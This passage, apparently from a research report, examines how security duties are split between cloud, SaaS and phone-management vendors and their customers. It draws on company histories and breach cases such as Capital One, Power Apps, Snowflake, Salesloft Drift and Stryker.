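| Who grants access? | The wholesaler, through accounts and the firewall | The wholesaler, through accounts, sharing settings and connected apps | The wholesaler decides whether the phone gets the file. The employee sets the passcode and grants other apps their permissions |
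| Who notices a leak? | The wholesaler, if it records activity and reads the logs | The wholesaler, if the vendor supplies logs or alerts and somebody reads them | The employee notices a lost phone. Security software may detect a malicious app |

Patching is the clearest of the three duties, because each piece of software has a maker and the guidance usually indicates who should install the fix on each copy. Granting access falls mostly to the wholesaler, though on the phone and in the SaaS product an ordinary employee can give others access to the file with a tap.

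Responsibility for noticing a leak is much less clear. Suppose a criminal steals a sales manager's password and downloads the file from the SaaS database. The vendor's software has worked as designed, and the login looks valid. The vendor may send an alert about an unfamiliar device, but if it goes only to the sales manager, who takes it for junk mail, nobody else will know. On the rented server, the wholesaler may get no alert unless it set one up. A phone's owner is more likely to notice a theft, but may see no sign of an app that quietly copies the file. Jansen and Grance leave monitoring to the customer, who can monitor only what the provider lets it see.

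The table shows who is responsible for a task such as patching a server, but not whether anyone is doing it. *Shared Responsibility for Cloud Security*, by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes guides to safe settings, calls understanding the division of responsibility "just the first step". Providers and customers then have to write procedures and follow them. CIS also quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 95% of cloud security failures over three years would be the customer's fault. That figure depends partly on how responsibility is divided. If a provider makes storage public by default but assigns configuration to the customer, a leak may count as the customer's failure.

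Customers can ask a provider for evidence about its share of the security work. AWS, for example, gives them documentation of its controls to use in their own evaluations. There is no such standard record of the customer's share, so only the wholesaler's own files, if it kept any, will show whether it installed its updates.

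## Company histories: which teams took over cloud, phones and SaaS

Providers' contracts leave each customer to decide which of its teams does its share of the security work. Company blogs, news reports, a lawsuit and a few academic studies describe how some firms decided. Vendors wrote many of these accounts to sell something, and firms that handled the job badly seldom wrote about it. We therefore know more about which arrangements firms tried than about how well they worked.

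### Cloud: from the company credit card to central rules

According to Fortune (2009), employees in the 1990s found it hard to get servers without the IT department knowing, because they first had to file a request for capital. SiliconANGLE's *A New Way To Measure Your Costs in the Cloud* (2011) described how cloud services changed this. In its example, IT tells a developer that it can't consider a request for test servers for months, so the developer signs up for AWS with a card, forgets to switch the servers off one weekend and gets a $5,000 bill. The finance department can spot a forgotten server on the bill, but not a database that is open to the internet, because it costs no more than a closed one.

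James Moor, who managed market risk at the Australian company Origin Energy, told an AWS conference in 2016 about doing much the same. Moor had a background in engineering and finance and wanted to test some data analysis on AWS, which was not an approved supplier. According to Lifehacker Australia, Moor paid with a corporate card. When the company network blocked AWS, the team carried on over free Wi-Fi from across the road, and later through a wireless dongle. Origin said that the team used only dummy data, and the company has since run about six data projects on AWS. The network block didn't stop the work, and it made the work harder for IT to see. Nobody in the story mentions a breach or an audit, so the projects probably became accepted because the tests succeeded.

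AWS blames this kind of bypassing on slow approvals, overstretched IT departments and business units with their own budgets. AWS has an interest in blaming IT, since it earns money either way, but Moor gave similar reasons.

Netflix ran its service mainly on AWS and let engineers deploy applications with little interference from the security team. They released code thousands of times a day and changed cloud settings about as often, according to Computer Weekly's *Netflix releases its AWS monitoring tool Security Monkey into the wild*. Nobody could have reviewed all those changes by hand, so in 2011 the security team built Security Monkey, a program that recorded the settings in the company's AWS accounts, checked them against a list of rules and reported risky changes. Netflix (2011) described an early version that also shut down servers with faulty firewall settings. AppSec USA's *Going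 Bananas for Cloud Security* (2015), a conference talk summary, mentions only tracking and auditing.

Products that scan a firm's own cloud settings in this way are now called cloud security posture management. AWS later offered its own, presenting it as a way to check new and existing resources against a customer's own guidelines "without creating a bureaucracy". Netflix announced in the public description of its tool, *Security Monkey*, that support would end in 2020 and told AWS users to switch to Amazon's service. AWS had taken over building the scanner, but customers still had to choose the rules and fix the problems it found.

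Engineers at Capital One, a US bank, had been writing separate scripts to keep their cloud accounts in order. In 2015 they began replacing these with a single tool, Cloud Custodian. The bank made it freely available in April 2016, according to AWSInsider's *Capital One Open Sources AWS Resource Management Tool* (2016). Users write each rule in a few lines, such as "no public storage", and the tool finds cloud resources that break the rule and can repair or delete them.

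By 2019, Capital One had rules for its cloud accounts at three levels: the whole enterprise, the line of business and the single account. *Automating the Management of the Operational Health of Cloud Accounts at Scale*, a set of slides by Walls, an engineer at the bank, shows who could enforce what. Enterprise-level rules could mostly just read settings and make a few permitted changes, while each line of business could modify and terminate its own resources. In live systems, the tool that enforced the rules fixed or deleted a faulty resource when somebody created it, but after an hour it only sent a notice, presumably to avoid switching off something that customers were using. A rule could also limit how many resources it acted on, for example to three, so that one badly written line wouldn't delete hundreds of servers.

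Most shared responsibility models overlook what happens when a server's owner leaves the company. At Capital One, another program updated the recorded owner when an employee left. Walls planned to send the owning team a ticket whenever a resource fell out of compliance, which works only if the ownership records are correct.

Regulation seems to have mattered more at Capital One than at Netflix. Walls lists banking's heavy regulation as one source of the bank's compliance problem. In a talk published by IT Revolution, Jennifer Brady, a former internal audit director, described running a team there that assessed the risks of new technology, including the move to the cloud. Neither Cloud Custodian nor the team prevented a large theft of the bank's cloud data in 2019. Other companies kept using the tool, and CNCF (2026), the foundation that now hosts it, promotes it as a check on infrastructure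 that AI agents create.

At Datadog, misconfigurations that the security team had already fixed kept coming back, because engineers described their servers in code and running the old code again recreated the mistakes. Kamp explains that Datadog moved the fix into the shared platform its engineers build on. Many companies now combine "paved roads", approved templates that developers can use without asking, with "guardrails", which block or warn about risky settings. Datadog also merged its security team with the team that keeps its service running. Kamp reports that open vulnerabilities have since fallen to zero, but doesn't explain how Datadog counts them, and the company sells the tools it used.

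### Phones: from the whole device to the work apps

IT departments brought in the first work smartphones themselves, according to Fortune (2014). BlackBerry's management software worked alongside a firm's mail server, so the people who ran email often ran the phones too. Hilaly, who invested in an early mobile device management company, recalls in *MobileIron IPO* that everyone in corporate IT still dismissed the iPhone as a consumer toy in January 2008, though "everyone" is surely an exaggeration. IT departments might have kept ignoring personal phones if fewer early iPhone owners had been executives, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Bring-Your-Own-Device Dilemma*.

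Before mobile device management (MDM) for iPhones was common, mail administrators had some control over which phones staff could use for work. They could set Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server, to refuse phones that did not encrypt their data. After an Apple software update, older iPhones no longer met that requirement. Rushkoff wrote in *iPhone's Bad Business* that users had to buy the newest iPhone or go back to a less fashionable phone, unless IT dropped the requirement.

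Intel's IT department accepted personal phones early. It began allowing company email on them in 2010, and the number of employee-owned handheld devices with access to company data rose from 140 in 2009 to 8,600 in 2010 (Baca and Beiser, 2011, *A Roadmap for Connecting Smart Phones to the Intel Wi-Fi Network*). By 2011, employees owned 17,000 of the 29,000 devices in the program (GCN, 2012). Intel planned to give fully managed devices access to every server. Phones with some protection, such as a passcode or remote wipe, would get access to a few services such as email, and unmanaged phones would get only an internet connection. Employees had to sign an agreement, and Intel could wipe their phones, but it did not track their personal communications.

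IBM had less choice about timing, because its employees brought their own devices "regardless of whether we formally allowed it", as IBM manager Tworek (2014) wrote. The company then spent almost a year working out a policy. *IBM Opened Pandora's Box When It Embraced BYOD* (Nelson, 2012) reports that 40,000 of IBM's 400,000 employees had company-issued BlackBerrys in 2012, while another 80,000 used other devices. Jeanette Horan, IBM's chief information officer, said that the bring-your-own-device arrangement saved no money and that the phones were full of software IBM didn't control. IBM allowed the iPhone 4S but banned its voice assistant, Siri, from the company's networks. *BYOD has Risks, IBM says NO, Siri* (Bernstein, 2012) explains that Siri sent whatever users asked it to a remote database.

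Other firms bought the new devices themselves. Proskauer, a New York law firm, gave iPads to 600 of its attorneys and used MobileIron's MDM software to see who had installed Apple's latest update and follow up with those who hadn't. Lev-Ram (2011), in *BYOD*, reported that the research firm Gartner had counted 23 companies selling such tools. MobileIron's revenue rose from $40.8 million in 2012 to $105.6 million in 2013, according to Denne, in *MobileIron forges on toward IPO*.

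### Resistance to wiping and monitoring

Staff objected to some of what MDM allowed. When the state of Michigan prepared to try out personal phones at work, users worried most about losing family photos to a remote wipe, IEEE Spectrum reported. A case at Design Tech Homes, a Texas company that issued no phones and asked its staff to use their own, showed that the worry was reasonable. Saman Rajaee, a salesman there, connected an iPhone to the company's mail server. When Rajaee gave two weeks' notice after 13 months, the company fired him at once, and its network administrator erased the phone. Rajaee lost more than 600 business contacts, along with family photos and videos, according to the complaint, which Courthouse News described.

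Rajaee sued in 2013 and lost his federal claims the next year. The court held that one of the two laws did not cover data stored on a phone, and that the other did not count the value of the erased data as a loss. Technology Law Source (2014), a law firm's blog, noted that the company had no policy on personal phones. The company could have warned its staff in advance, or used software that keeps work data in a separate container and wiped only that. Design Tech was the least-cost avoider in Calabresi's sense, but at least under federal law the loss fell on Rajaee, so the company had little financial reason to take more care.

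Managing only the work apps became the usual compromise. Tworek called this a big challenge for large companies, which were used to locking down each device. IBM would erase only company data from a personal phone, and refused to locate a missing one even if the owner asked, to avoid breaking privacy laws in many countries. Still, in December 2024, Amar Bhakta, a manager at Apple, sued the company, alleging that it makes employees give up their privacy when they use personal devices for work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

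Phone management also merged with desktop management. IBM first managed phones with Endpoint Manager, which already secured more than 550,000 of its laptops and workstations. IBM (2013) advertised it as a single system for patching computers and wiping phones. IBM then bought the maker of MaaS360, a cloud-based MDM product, and moved more than 70,000 of its own users to it within a month. These accounts also advertise the two products, but they suggest that the team in charge of laptops took over phones as well, though separate teams could use the same product.

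### SaaS: the buyer as administrator

Many writers expected SaaS to move control from IT to business units. Gerdsmeier and Wespi's master's thesis, *The Influence of Software-as-a-Service on IT Decision Authority* (2019), gives the usual reason: people without much technical knowledge can run such software themselves. For example, an HR department that buys a recruiting service can add users and change settings without asking for a server or a programmer.

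In *The Impact of Software as a Service on IS Authority*, Winkler, Goebel and colleagues (2011) interviewed staff at four firms that used Salesforce, an online program for managing customer records. Business units ran Salesforce in two of the firms, and IT ran it in the other two.

At a German toolmaker with 600 employees, the sales department pushed for Salesforce and had it working in a week. The company had cut its IT staff to seven and was glad to be rid of the work. One person in sales made most of the decisions and changes, though users with a problem still called the IT help desk first. At a drug-services company with 10,000 employees, a team on the business side ran the software. The team included sales staff and former system administrators, and passed about 40% of users' requests on to IT.

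At the high-tech company in the study, by contrast, business units had tried several times to introduce this type of software and failed, so IT set up a special team that introduced it and kept responsibility for it. At a private school for executives, a former head of IT had brought in Salesforce in 2006 without planning a handover. The successor considered the lack of a plan a weakness and by about early 2011 had passed much of the responsibility for changes to the communications department.

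In a later survey of 207 firms, Winkler and Brown (*Horizontal Allocation of Decision Rights for On-Premise Applications and Software-as-a-Service*, 2013) found that control of an application was associated with who had first proposed it, how widely the firm used it, and how well IT understood the business. None of these factors measures who could best secure the application. If the wholesaler's sales team proposes a customer database, that team will probably decide who can export the customer list.

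Winkler and colleagues can't show whether the business units neglected security. They recorded 13 interview passages about privacy and security but dropped them from the analysis because they saw no logical link to the question of who governs an application. They also found the firms they studied through a list of Salesforce's reference customers, which is unlikely to include failed projects.

### Tools that gave central teams a say in SaaS

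Central teams regained some influence over SaaS through three kinds of tools, one of which was single sign-on. Employees log in to one company service, which confirms their identity to each connected application. The identity team, which manages employees' accounts, can cut off a departing employee's access to all of those applications at once. If company policy requires every new product to support single sign-on, the team also learns about each one before staff start using it. But a department can still buy a product with its own passwords and never connect it.

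A cloud access security broker looks for those products by inspecting traffic between employees and the internet, or the network's records of it, and lists the services that staff use. It can also block uploads to unapproved services. A broker that watches only the office network would have missed Moor's team, which was using the Wi-Fi across the road. Large vendors soon wanted such tools, and Microsoft bought the broker company Adallom in 2015.

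SaaS posture management tools check the settings of these applications, as Security Monkey did for AWS. They connect to an application as an administrator and read settings such as whether anyone with a link can open a file. The sales department often holds the administrator's account, so the security team may need its help to connect the tool. Someone who knows the work must also judge whether an open link is a mistake or intentional, for example because the firm uses it to share its price list.

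### Who bought, who configured and what moved the duty

| Case | Who bought it | Who configured it | What shifted or settled the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin Energy, cloud | A risk manager | The manager's own team | Probably the success of the tests |
| Netflix, cloud | The company | Engineers, with checks by the security team | Too many changes to review by hand |
| Capital One, cloud | The company | Engineers, under rules at three levels | Scale and banking regulation |
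| Datadog, cloud | The company | Engineers, under rules in a shared platform | Mistakes that kept coming back |
| Intel, phones | Employees and the company | Users, within limits set by IT | Demand from staff |
| IBM, phones | Employees and the company | Users, within limits set by IT | Staff who didn't wait for permission |
| Toolmaker, Salesforce | Sales | Sales | Cuts to the IT department |
| Drug-services company, Salesforce | The business | A business team, with IT | The replacement of two older systems |
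| High-tech company, Salesforce | IT, with the business | IT | Failed attempts by business units |
| School, Salesforce | IT | IT, later mostly the business | A new head of IT |

The table has no column for who was accountable for a breach because none of these accounts names that person. They describe who wrote the rules, changed the settings or received the alerts. Capital One comes closest because each server has a named owner, but that owner may be responsible only for repairs.

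No firm in the table says that a breach led it to change which team handled security. This is only weak evidence that breaches don't matter, because companies describing their security in public would rather credit foresight. IBM wrote that it wanted to avoid "becoming another news story", which suggests that other companies' breaches had some influence.

### A common sequence and its exceptions

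A rough summary of these histories has four stages: staff adopt a technology without permission, the firm finds that it is exposed, a central team makes an inventory, and local teams then run their own systems under central rules. IBM's experience with phones fits the first three stages fairly well, although the company seems to have worried about exposure rather than had an actual incident.

Many other cases lack the first stage. Proskauer bought its own iPads, Netflix chose AWS at the company level, and IT departments introduced Salesforce at two of the four firms that Winkler and colleagues studied. Netflix engineers were already running their own systems when the security team built a tool to watch them, so local ownership also came before the inventory there. Control also moved in different directions, away from the center at the school and toward it at the high-tech company.

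Phones are an exception at the end of the sequence. Intel and IBM kept control in IT and gave no security role to the business units whose staff used the phones. The local owner was the employee, who set the passcode and reported the phone if it was lost. This is much weaker ownership than a team of engineers has over its servers, because the employee has no security training or budget and can refuse to enroll the phone.

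The sequence therefore describes unapproved adoption better than adoption in general. It also fits cloud better than SaaS, where a business unit may keep control simply because it proposed the product.

The dates allow only rough estimates of how long each stage took. Employers waited three years after the first iPhone sales for Apple's management system. Intel went from 140 personal devices to a program with 17,000 in about two years. Capital One took at most four years to go from its first version of Cloud Custodian to rules at three levels. The school took more than four years to hand Salesforce over to the business.

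The last stage has taken much longer across the cloud market. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) draws on Datadog's analysis of thousands of organizations. Many managed their AWS accounts centrally, and a growing number were adopting data perimeters. These rules let trusted users reach data only from expected networks, which makes a stolen password less useful. Nineteen years after EC2 opened, most organizations still had no central control over those rules.

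## Case reports: breaches through misconfigured cloud, SaaS and mobile systems

Companies seldom write publicly about their own misconfigurations, so most accounts come from outsiders such as security researchers, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers. These outsiders have examined only a few firms, but they often name the setting that failed and the party that should have chosen a safer one.

### Alteryx's open storage

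On October 6, 2017, Chris Vickery of UpGuard, a company that sells security monitoring, found a folder named "alteryxdownload" on Amazon's S3 storage service. According to UpGuard's *Home Economics* (2017), the folder contained mostly software releases and development files from Alteryx, a California data analytics firm. It also held a 36-gigabyte marketing file from the credit bureau Experian, with a row for each of 123 million US households. The file's 248 columns included home addresses, mortgage details and labels such as "Cat Enthusiast".

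S3 folders are private by default, but somebody had opened this one to "Authenticated Users". That setting gave access to anyone with an AWS account, not just to people Alteryx had approved, as the name might suggest. More than a million users had an account, and anybody else could sign up for free. UpGuard doesn't identify who chose the setting. Alteryx may have created the folder to distribute software, for which wide access is reasonable, and somebody may have later added the household data without checking who could read it.

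This was a misconfiguration, since a safe setting was available and was the default. But AWS was partly to blame, because a clearer name, such as "anyone with an AWS account", would have cost it little and helped every customer. AWS may therefore have been the least-cost avoider for this mistake.

Experian told Forbes that the problem was Alteryx's and did not involve Experian's own systems, according to Packet Storm's *Alteryx S3 leak leaves 123m American households exposed*. But Experian had supplied the data, and the households had little say in where it went. UpGuard blamed firms for vetting their suppliers poorly, though UpGuard's own security ratings would not have given Experian much warning, since Alteryx scored 692 out of 950 and Experian itself only 728.

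Alteryx closed the folder as soon as it heard from UpGuard. Hackett (2017), in *Data Breach Exposes 123 Million U.S. Households*, called the incident a breach, but UpGuard showed that strangers could have downloaded the file and did not report that a criminal had done so.

### The theft from Capital One

In 2019, a thief copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One's AWS storage, according to ORX, an association that collects reports of losses at financial firms. The bank already had Cloud Custodian to look for risky settings. A rule such as "no public storage" would not have helped, because the storage wasn't public and the thief used valid credentials. In outline, the attack had four steps:

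1. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall in front of a web application, so an outsider could make a rented AWS server send requests of the outsider's choosing. This is called server-side request forgery.
2. The outsider used such a request to reach the metadata service, an internal address where AWS gives each rented server temporary credentials.
3. Those credentials carried the permissions of the role that Capital One had assigned to the firewall. The role could list and read the bank's stored files, which a firewall has little reason to do.
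4. The thief listed the storage folders and copied their contents in bulk.

Under AWS's shared responsibility model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall and the role, while AWS ran the metadata service. Changing any one of the three could have stopped the theft or made it much smaller, which in Varian's terms is closer to a best-shot problem than a weakest-link one. Each company could therefore also point to a step the other controlled.

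In October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon's part in the Capital One breach. They argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office. They wrote that Google's and Microsoft's clouds had mandatory protections against such forged requests and AWS did not, CIO Dive reported. Wyden's office also released an August 2018 email that appeared to warn Amazon of the problem, and Amazon's promise to look into it, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Ask FTC to Probe Amazon Actions in Capital One Breach*.

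Amazon called the senators' claim "baseless", SecureWorld reported. In The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, Amazon said that the thief had attacked a misconfigured Capital One firewall, and that the forged request was one of many later steps and could have been replaced by another method.

Amazon was right about the firewall, but its claim about other methods is harder to check because it concerns attacks that never happened. If two competitors had already protected all their customers against forged requests, Amazon could probably have done the same. In November 2019 it released a version of the metadata service designed to resist such requests, but customers had to switch to it themselves. The FTC would confirm only that it had received the senators' letter.

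Capital One spent more than $100 million responding to the breach, ORX noted, and later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action by customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank $80 million. The Federal Reserve gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management, according to CIO Dive.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) mainly addresses Capital One's risk management and oversight rather than the firewall. The regulator found that the bank had failed to set up effective risk assessment before it began moving to the cloud in about 2015. Its internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses and did not report others effectively to the board's audit committee. When the auditors raised certain concerns, the board failed to hold management accountable. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these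 findings, and the regulator gave it some credit for notifying customers and repairing the damage.

The order is the clearest official statement in any of these cases of how duties were divided inside the company. The OCC attributed the failure to the people who were supposed to check the engineers' work and to the directors above them. The order can't establish Amazon's share of the blame, because the OCC was penalizing a bank under banking rules.

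### A default in Microsoft Power Apps

Alteryx and Capital One each made their own mistakes, but in 2021 hundreds of websites built with Microsoft's Power Apps turned out to share a single mistake. Power Apps lets people with little programming experience build applications, including public websites called portals. A health department might build a portal where residents book vaccinations. Everybody should be able to see the open appointments, but not the names of people who have already booked.

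A portal's designer could turn on a feed that let other programs read the portal's lists. The underlying tables had permissions that kept strangers out, but these did not apply to the lists unless the designer also selected "Enable Table Permissions" on a different tab. That option was off by default, so a designer who only turned on the feed published the whole list, including names.

An analyst at UpGuard found the first exposed portal on May 24, 2021. The company then searched for others and found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals, according to UpGuard's *By Design* (2021). It notified 47 organizations whose portals exposed a total of 38 million records. J.B. Hunt, a trucking company, exposed about 253,000 records with what looked like Social Security numbers. Indiana exposed COVID-19 data about almost 750,000 people.

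UpGuard reported the default to Microsoft as a vulnerability on June 24. Microsoft closed the case five days later because it considered the behavior "by design". Microsoft's manual warned that the feed would be public without the extra setting, and UpGuard agreed that this was not strictly a software vulnerability.

The warning had not worked, though. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed their portals' security and missed the problem. Microsoft's own staff had missed it too, and one of the company's portals exposed 332,000 contacts from its global payroll service. It seems hard to blame customers for missing a setting that the maker's own employees overlooked. The default was documented but apparently not widely known, so Microsoft's answer might be harder to defend under the CVE Program's 2026 rules, where both factors count.

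In early August, Microsoft made the data private by default and released a tool that checks portals for open lists, according to SiliconANGLE's *Misconfigured Microsoft Power Apps applications found to expose 38M records* (2021). The timing gives some support to the claim that vendors change unsafe defaults only when those defaults hurt their own business. The June report had described the default and listed exposed government portals, but Microsoft changed the default only after UpGuard had alerted large customers and found Microsoft's own data exposed. The change still came before the story became national news on August 23. Microsoft may have needed the time to make the change, but it gave no hint of one in its first answer.

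Customers took most of the blame and did most of the cleanup. Indiana signed a document confirming facts about the exposure, which UpGuard cites as confirmation that the state had misconfigured the portal. The state's chief information officer nevertheless accused UpGuard of looking for flaws to win business, which UpGuard denied. Indiana could not tell on its own whether anyone else had copied the data, because Microsoft held the access logs. Microsoft later supplied the logs, which showed that nobody else had.

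UpGuard's attempts to warn New York City's transit authority also show how hard it can be to find the person responsible for a setting. It submitted the authority's complaint form on July 2 and got an automatic reply saying an answer could take up to 15 days. A week later an analyst called the head office but reached only the business services department. UpGuard wrote to the state's IT office, then reached a city IT employee through a mutual friend, who passed on the address of the city's security operations center. Somebody had closed the portal by the next day, July 16, about two weeks after UpGuard's first attempt.

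### Snowflake customers without a second factor

Power Apps let strangers in without a password. Snowflake, which runs cloud databases where companies store and analyze large amounts of data, required a password but, for many customers, nothing more. Criminals began logging in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords on April 14, 2024. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, notified about 165 organizations that they might have lost data, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024).

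Mandiant traced every case it handled to customers' stolen credentials and found no evidence of a break-in at Snowflake itself, SecurityWeek reported. The criminals got most of the passwords from malware on computers outside Snowflake. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reports that the passwords were so useful because the affected accounts didn't require multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. It also helped the criminals that in many cases nobody had changed the passwords for as long as four years, and that some accounts had network rules that were too permissive.

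Mandiant found no flaw in Snowflake's product, so these were misconfigurations, but Snowflake's defaults had made them likely. Until Snowflake changed the defaults in late 2024, new accounts had no built-in policy requiring users to enroll in multi-factor authentication, according to its notice of the change.

According to BTW Media, Snowflake said in its annual report that the break-ins happened because customers had not met their obligations. BTW Media replied that a customer's ability to change a setting determines who had to configure it, but not whether the provider's defaults and warnings were adequate. It also pointed out that Snowflake could see across all its customers. This seems right, because a retailer could see only its own logins, while Snowflake could tell how many customers relied on passwords alone.

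The lawsuits tested whether a shared responsibility model protects a provider in court. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2024) combined dozens of federal cases in Montana, where Snowflake has its principal executive office. The plaintiffs alleged that the thieves took data about more than 500 million people. Snowflake opposed combining the cases because each break-in had used a different client's credentials. The panel rejected that argument, partly because of "unresolved questions" about the limits of Snowflake's shared responsibility model and how the company had implemented it.

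A year later, the Montana judge refused to dismiss negligence and other claims against Snowflake and its customers Ticketmaster and LendingTree (Grande, 2025, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*). The thieves had taken 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). The ruling let the consumers sue but did not decide whether Snowflake had been negligent. A written division of duties therefore did not get Snowflake out of the case early.

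The first known payments came from Snowflake's customers. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) permanently dismissed those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake in December 2025, at both sides' request. The court's case page, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, lists the same outcome for the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs.

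Snowflake announced that it would require a second login factor by default for human users in any account created from October 2024. Existing customers were harder to change because some of their users logged in through other companies' analysis tools, and some users were programs that signed in with a password and could not enter a code from a phone.

Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* set out three stages. People using Snowflake's web interface would need a second factor starting between September 2025 and January 2026. New users would need stronger logins everywhere from May to July 2026, and all remaining users and programs would need them from August to October. Snowflake had moved the final deadline from August to October after customers complained that the original timetable was too complex.

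The final deadline was more than two years after the thefts. The storage example in the section on economic theory assumed that a provider could change a default once, for a fixed cost. Snowflake's timetable suggests that this assumption is realistic for new accounts but much too simple for existing ones, because customers may have built systems that depend on the unsafe setting.

### Access tokens from Salesloft Drift

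Between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to take data from Salesforce accounts. The tokens connected Salesforce to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. A second login factor would not have stopped the thieves, because they did not log in as people. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

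Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what the thieves did next in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The thieves counted the records in an account, including customers, users and support cases, then exported large numbers of them and searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and Snowflake tokens. A support case can contain a password that somebody pasted in while asking for help, so a theft of sales records could lead to break-ins on other systems.

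The investigators' account begins after the tokens were stolen and rules out a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. A customer could have connected Drift exactly as instructed and still lost data, so the breach did not necessarily involve a misconfiguration. Customers could limit their losses by giving Drift less access or keeping passwords out of their support records. The language model in Drift apparently played no part, and the thieves could have used any connected app with the same access.

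On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. They did so without waiting to settle whose duty it was. They were best able to act because they could end the access for everyone at once, whereas 700 customers would each have had to find the connection and cut it.

On August 28, Larsen and colleagues widened their warning, telling Drift's customers to treat every token stored in the product as stolen. The thieves had also used Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A firm that had reviewed only its Salesforce connection now had to check the rest, which would have been difficult without a list of what its staff had connected to Drift.

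Thefts of this kind have continued. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who collect tokens from third-party SaaS products and use them to quietly steal large amounts of data. Compromised identities, such as stolen logins or tokens, underlay 83% of the compromises Google analyzed.

### Attacks on phone management systems

Taking over phones one at a time is slow, and each holds only one employee's data. The server that manages the phones holds a list of the whole workforce and can send commands to every phone. In July 2023, Norway's government disclosed that attackers had broken into a platform shared by 12 ministries. They had used a previously unknown flaw to get past the login of Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile (EPMM), a product for managing phones. The flaw was in Ivanti's software, so the breach was not caused by a setting the ministries had overlooked.

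Infosecurity Magazine's *European Governments Breached in Zero-Day Attacks Targeting Ivanti* reports that Ivanti told the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about vulnerabilities in Endpoint Manager Mobile (EPMM) on January 29, 2026. Attackers had got into systems at the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council for the Judiciary. On January 30, Valtori, which runs IT for the Finnish government, discovered a breach of the phone management service it provides to agencies.

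The Record reported that the intruders in the Dutch case saw names, business email addresses and telephone numbers. Ivanti had to write the fix, and its customers had to install it. Even customers who installed it on the day of the warning would have been too late if the attackers were already inside. The European Commission disclosed a similar attack on its phone management system but did not name the product.

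In the largest known case, attackers wiped devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company, on March 11, 2026. An anonymous source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing computers and phones, to send a remote wipe command to all connected devices. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, responded with a warning about attacks on such systems. Intelligence Community News' *CISA issues cyberattack alert, recommendations* quotes the agency as describing activity that "misuses legitimate endpoint management software". No product flaw was reported, and the agency's wording suggests that Intune worked as designed.

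BleepingComputer's *CISA urges US orgs to secure Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker breach* puts the number of affected devices at nearly 80,000. The attackers claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, according to MassDevice, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Stryker told investors in April that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results, but that it did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast.

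An unnamed Stryker employee said that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's contents, KrebsOnSecurity reported. Howell and colleagues had called remote wipe unreliable because a thief can switch a stolen phone off. Stryker's employees still had their phones and presumably kept them on, so the wipe command could reach them. Employees who let their employer erase their phones also have to trust it to keep intruders out of the console.

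It is less clear how the attackers got control of the console. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026), a letter that Stryker filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says the incident affected the company's Entra ID environment. Entra ID is Microsoft's system for accounts and logins, so an intruder with enough privileges there could probably have become an Intune administrator.

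Three days after the attack, Microsoft published advice on securing Intune. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, summarizes the advice as giving administrators only the permissions they need, making their accounts hard to steal, and requiring a second administrator to approve drastic actions. The last measure would stop an intruder with one administrator's account from wiping all of a company's phones, but not an intruder with two. Customers still had to switch these protections on themselves, and whether Stryker's case was a misconfiguration depends on which ones it had left off.

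### Who could have changed the settings

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. UpGuard found the Alteryx folder and the Power Apps portals by looking for data open to the public, a method that would not reveal a theft made with a stolen password. Plaintiffs' lawyers prefer cases with millions of victims, and banks have regulators who can demand their audit records. If the wholesaler lost 20,000 customer records through a shared link, researchers, lawyers and regulators would probably never hear of it. Famous cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a particular setting is wrong, and they may make the role of large vendors look bigger than it is.

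These cases are better evidence about how security duties shift between customers and vendors. Microsoft and Snowflake both left customers with a duty that the vendor could perform for everyone by setting a default, and both changed the default after large exposures. This supports the claim that contracts matter more than the ability to perform a duty in deciding who first gets it. It also suggests that the arrangement may not last once the vendor faces complaints or lawsuits.

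The evidence that business units underinvest in security is weaker. Business units often build Power Apps portals, but UpGuard didn't compare those portals with ones built by IT departments. At Capital One, the OCC faulted the auditors and the board, who had no reason to rush a launch.

| Case | Setting at fault | Who could have changed it | Who was supposed to | Who changed it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
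| Alteryx, 2017 | Folder open to every AWS account holder | Alteryx. AWS could have renamed the option | Alteryx | Alteryx |
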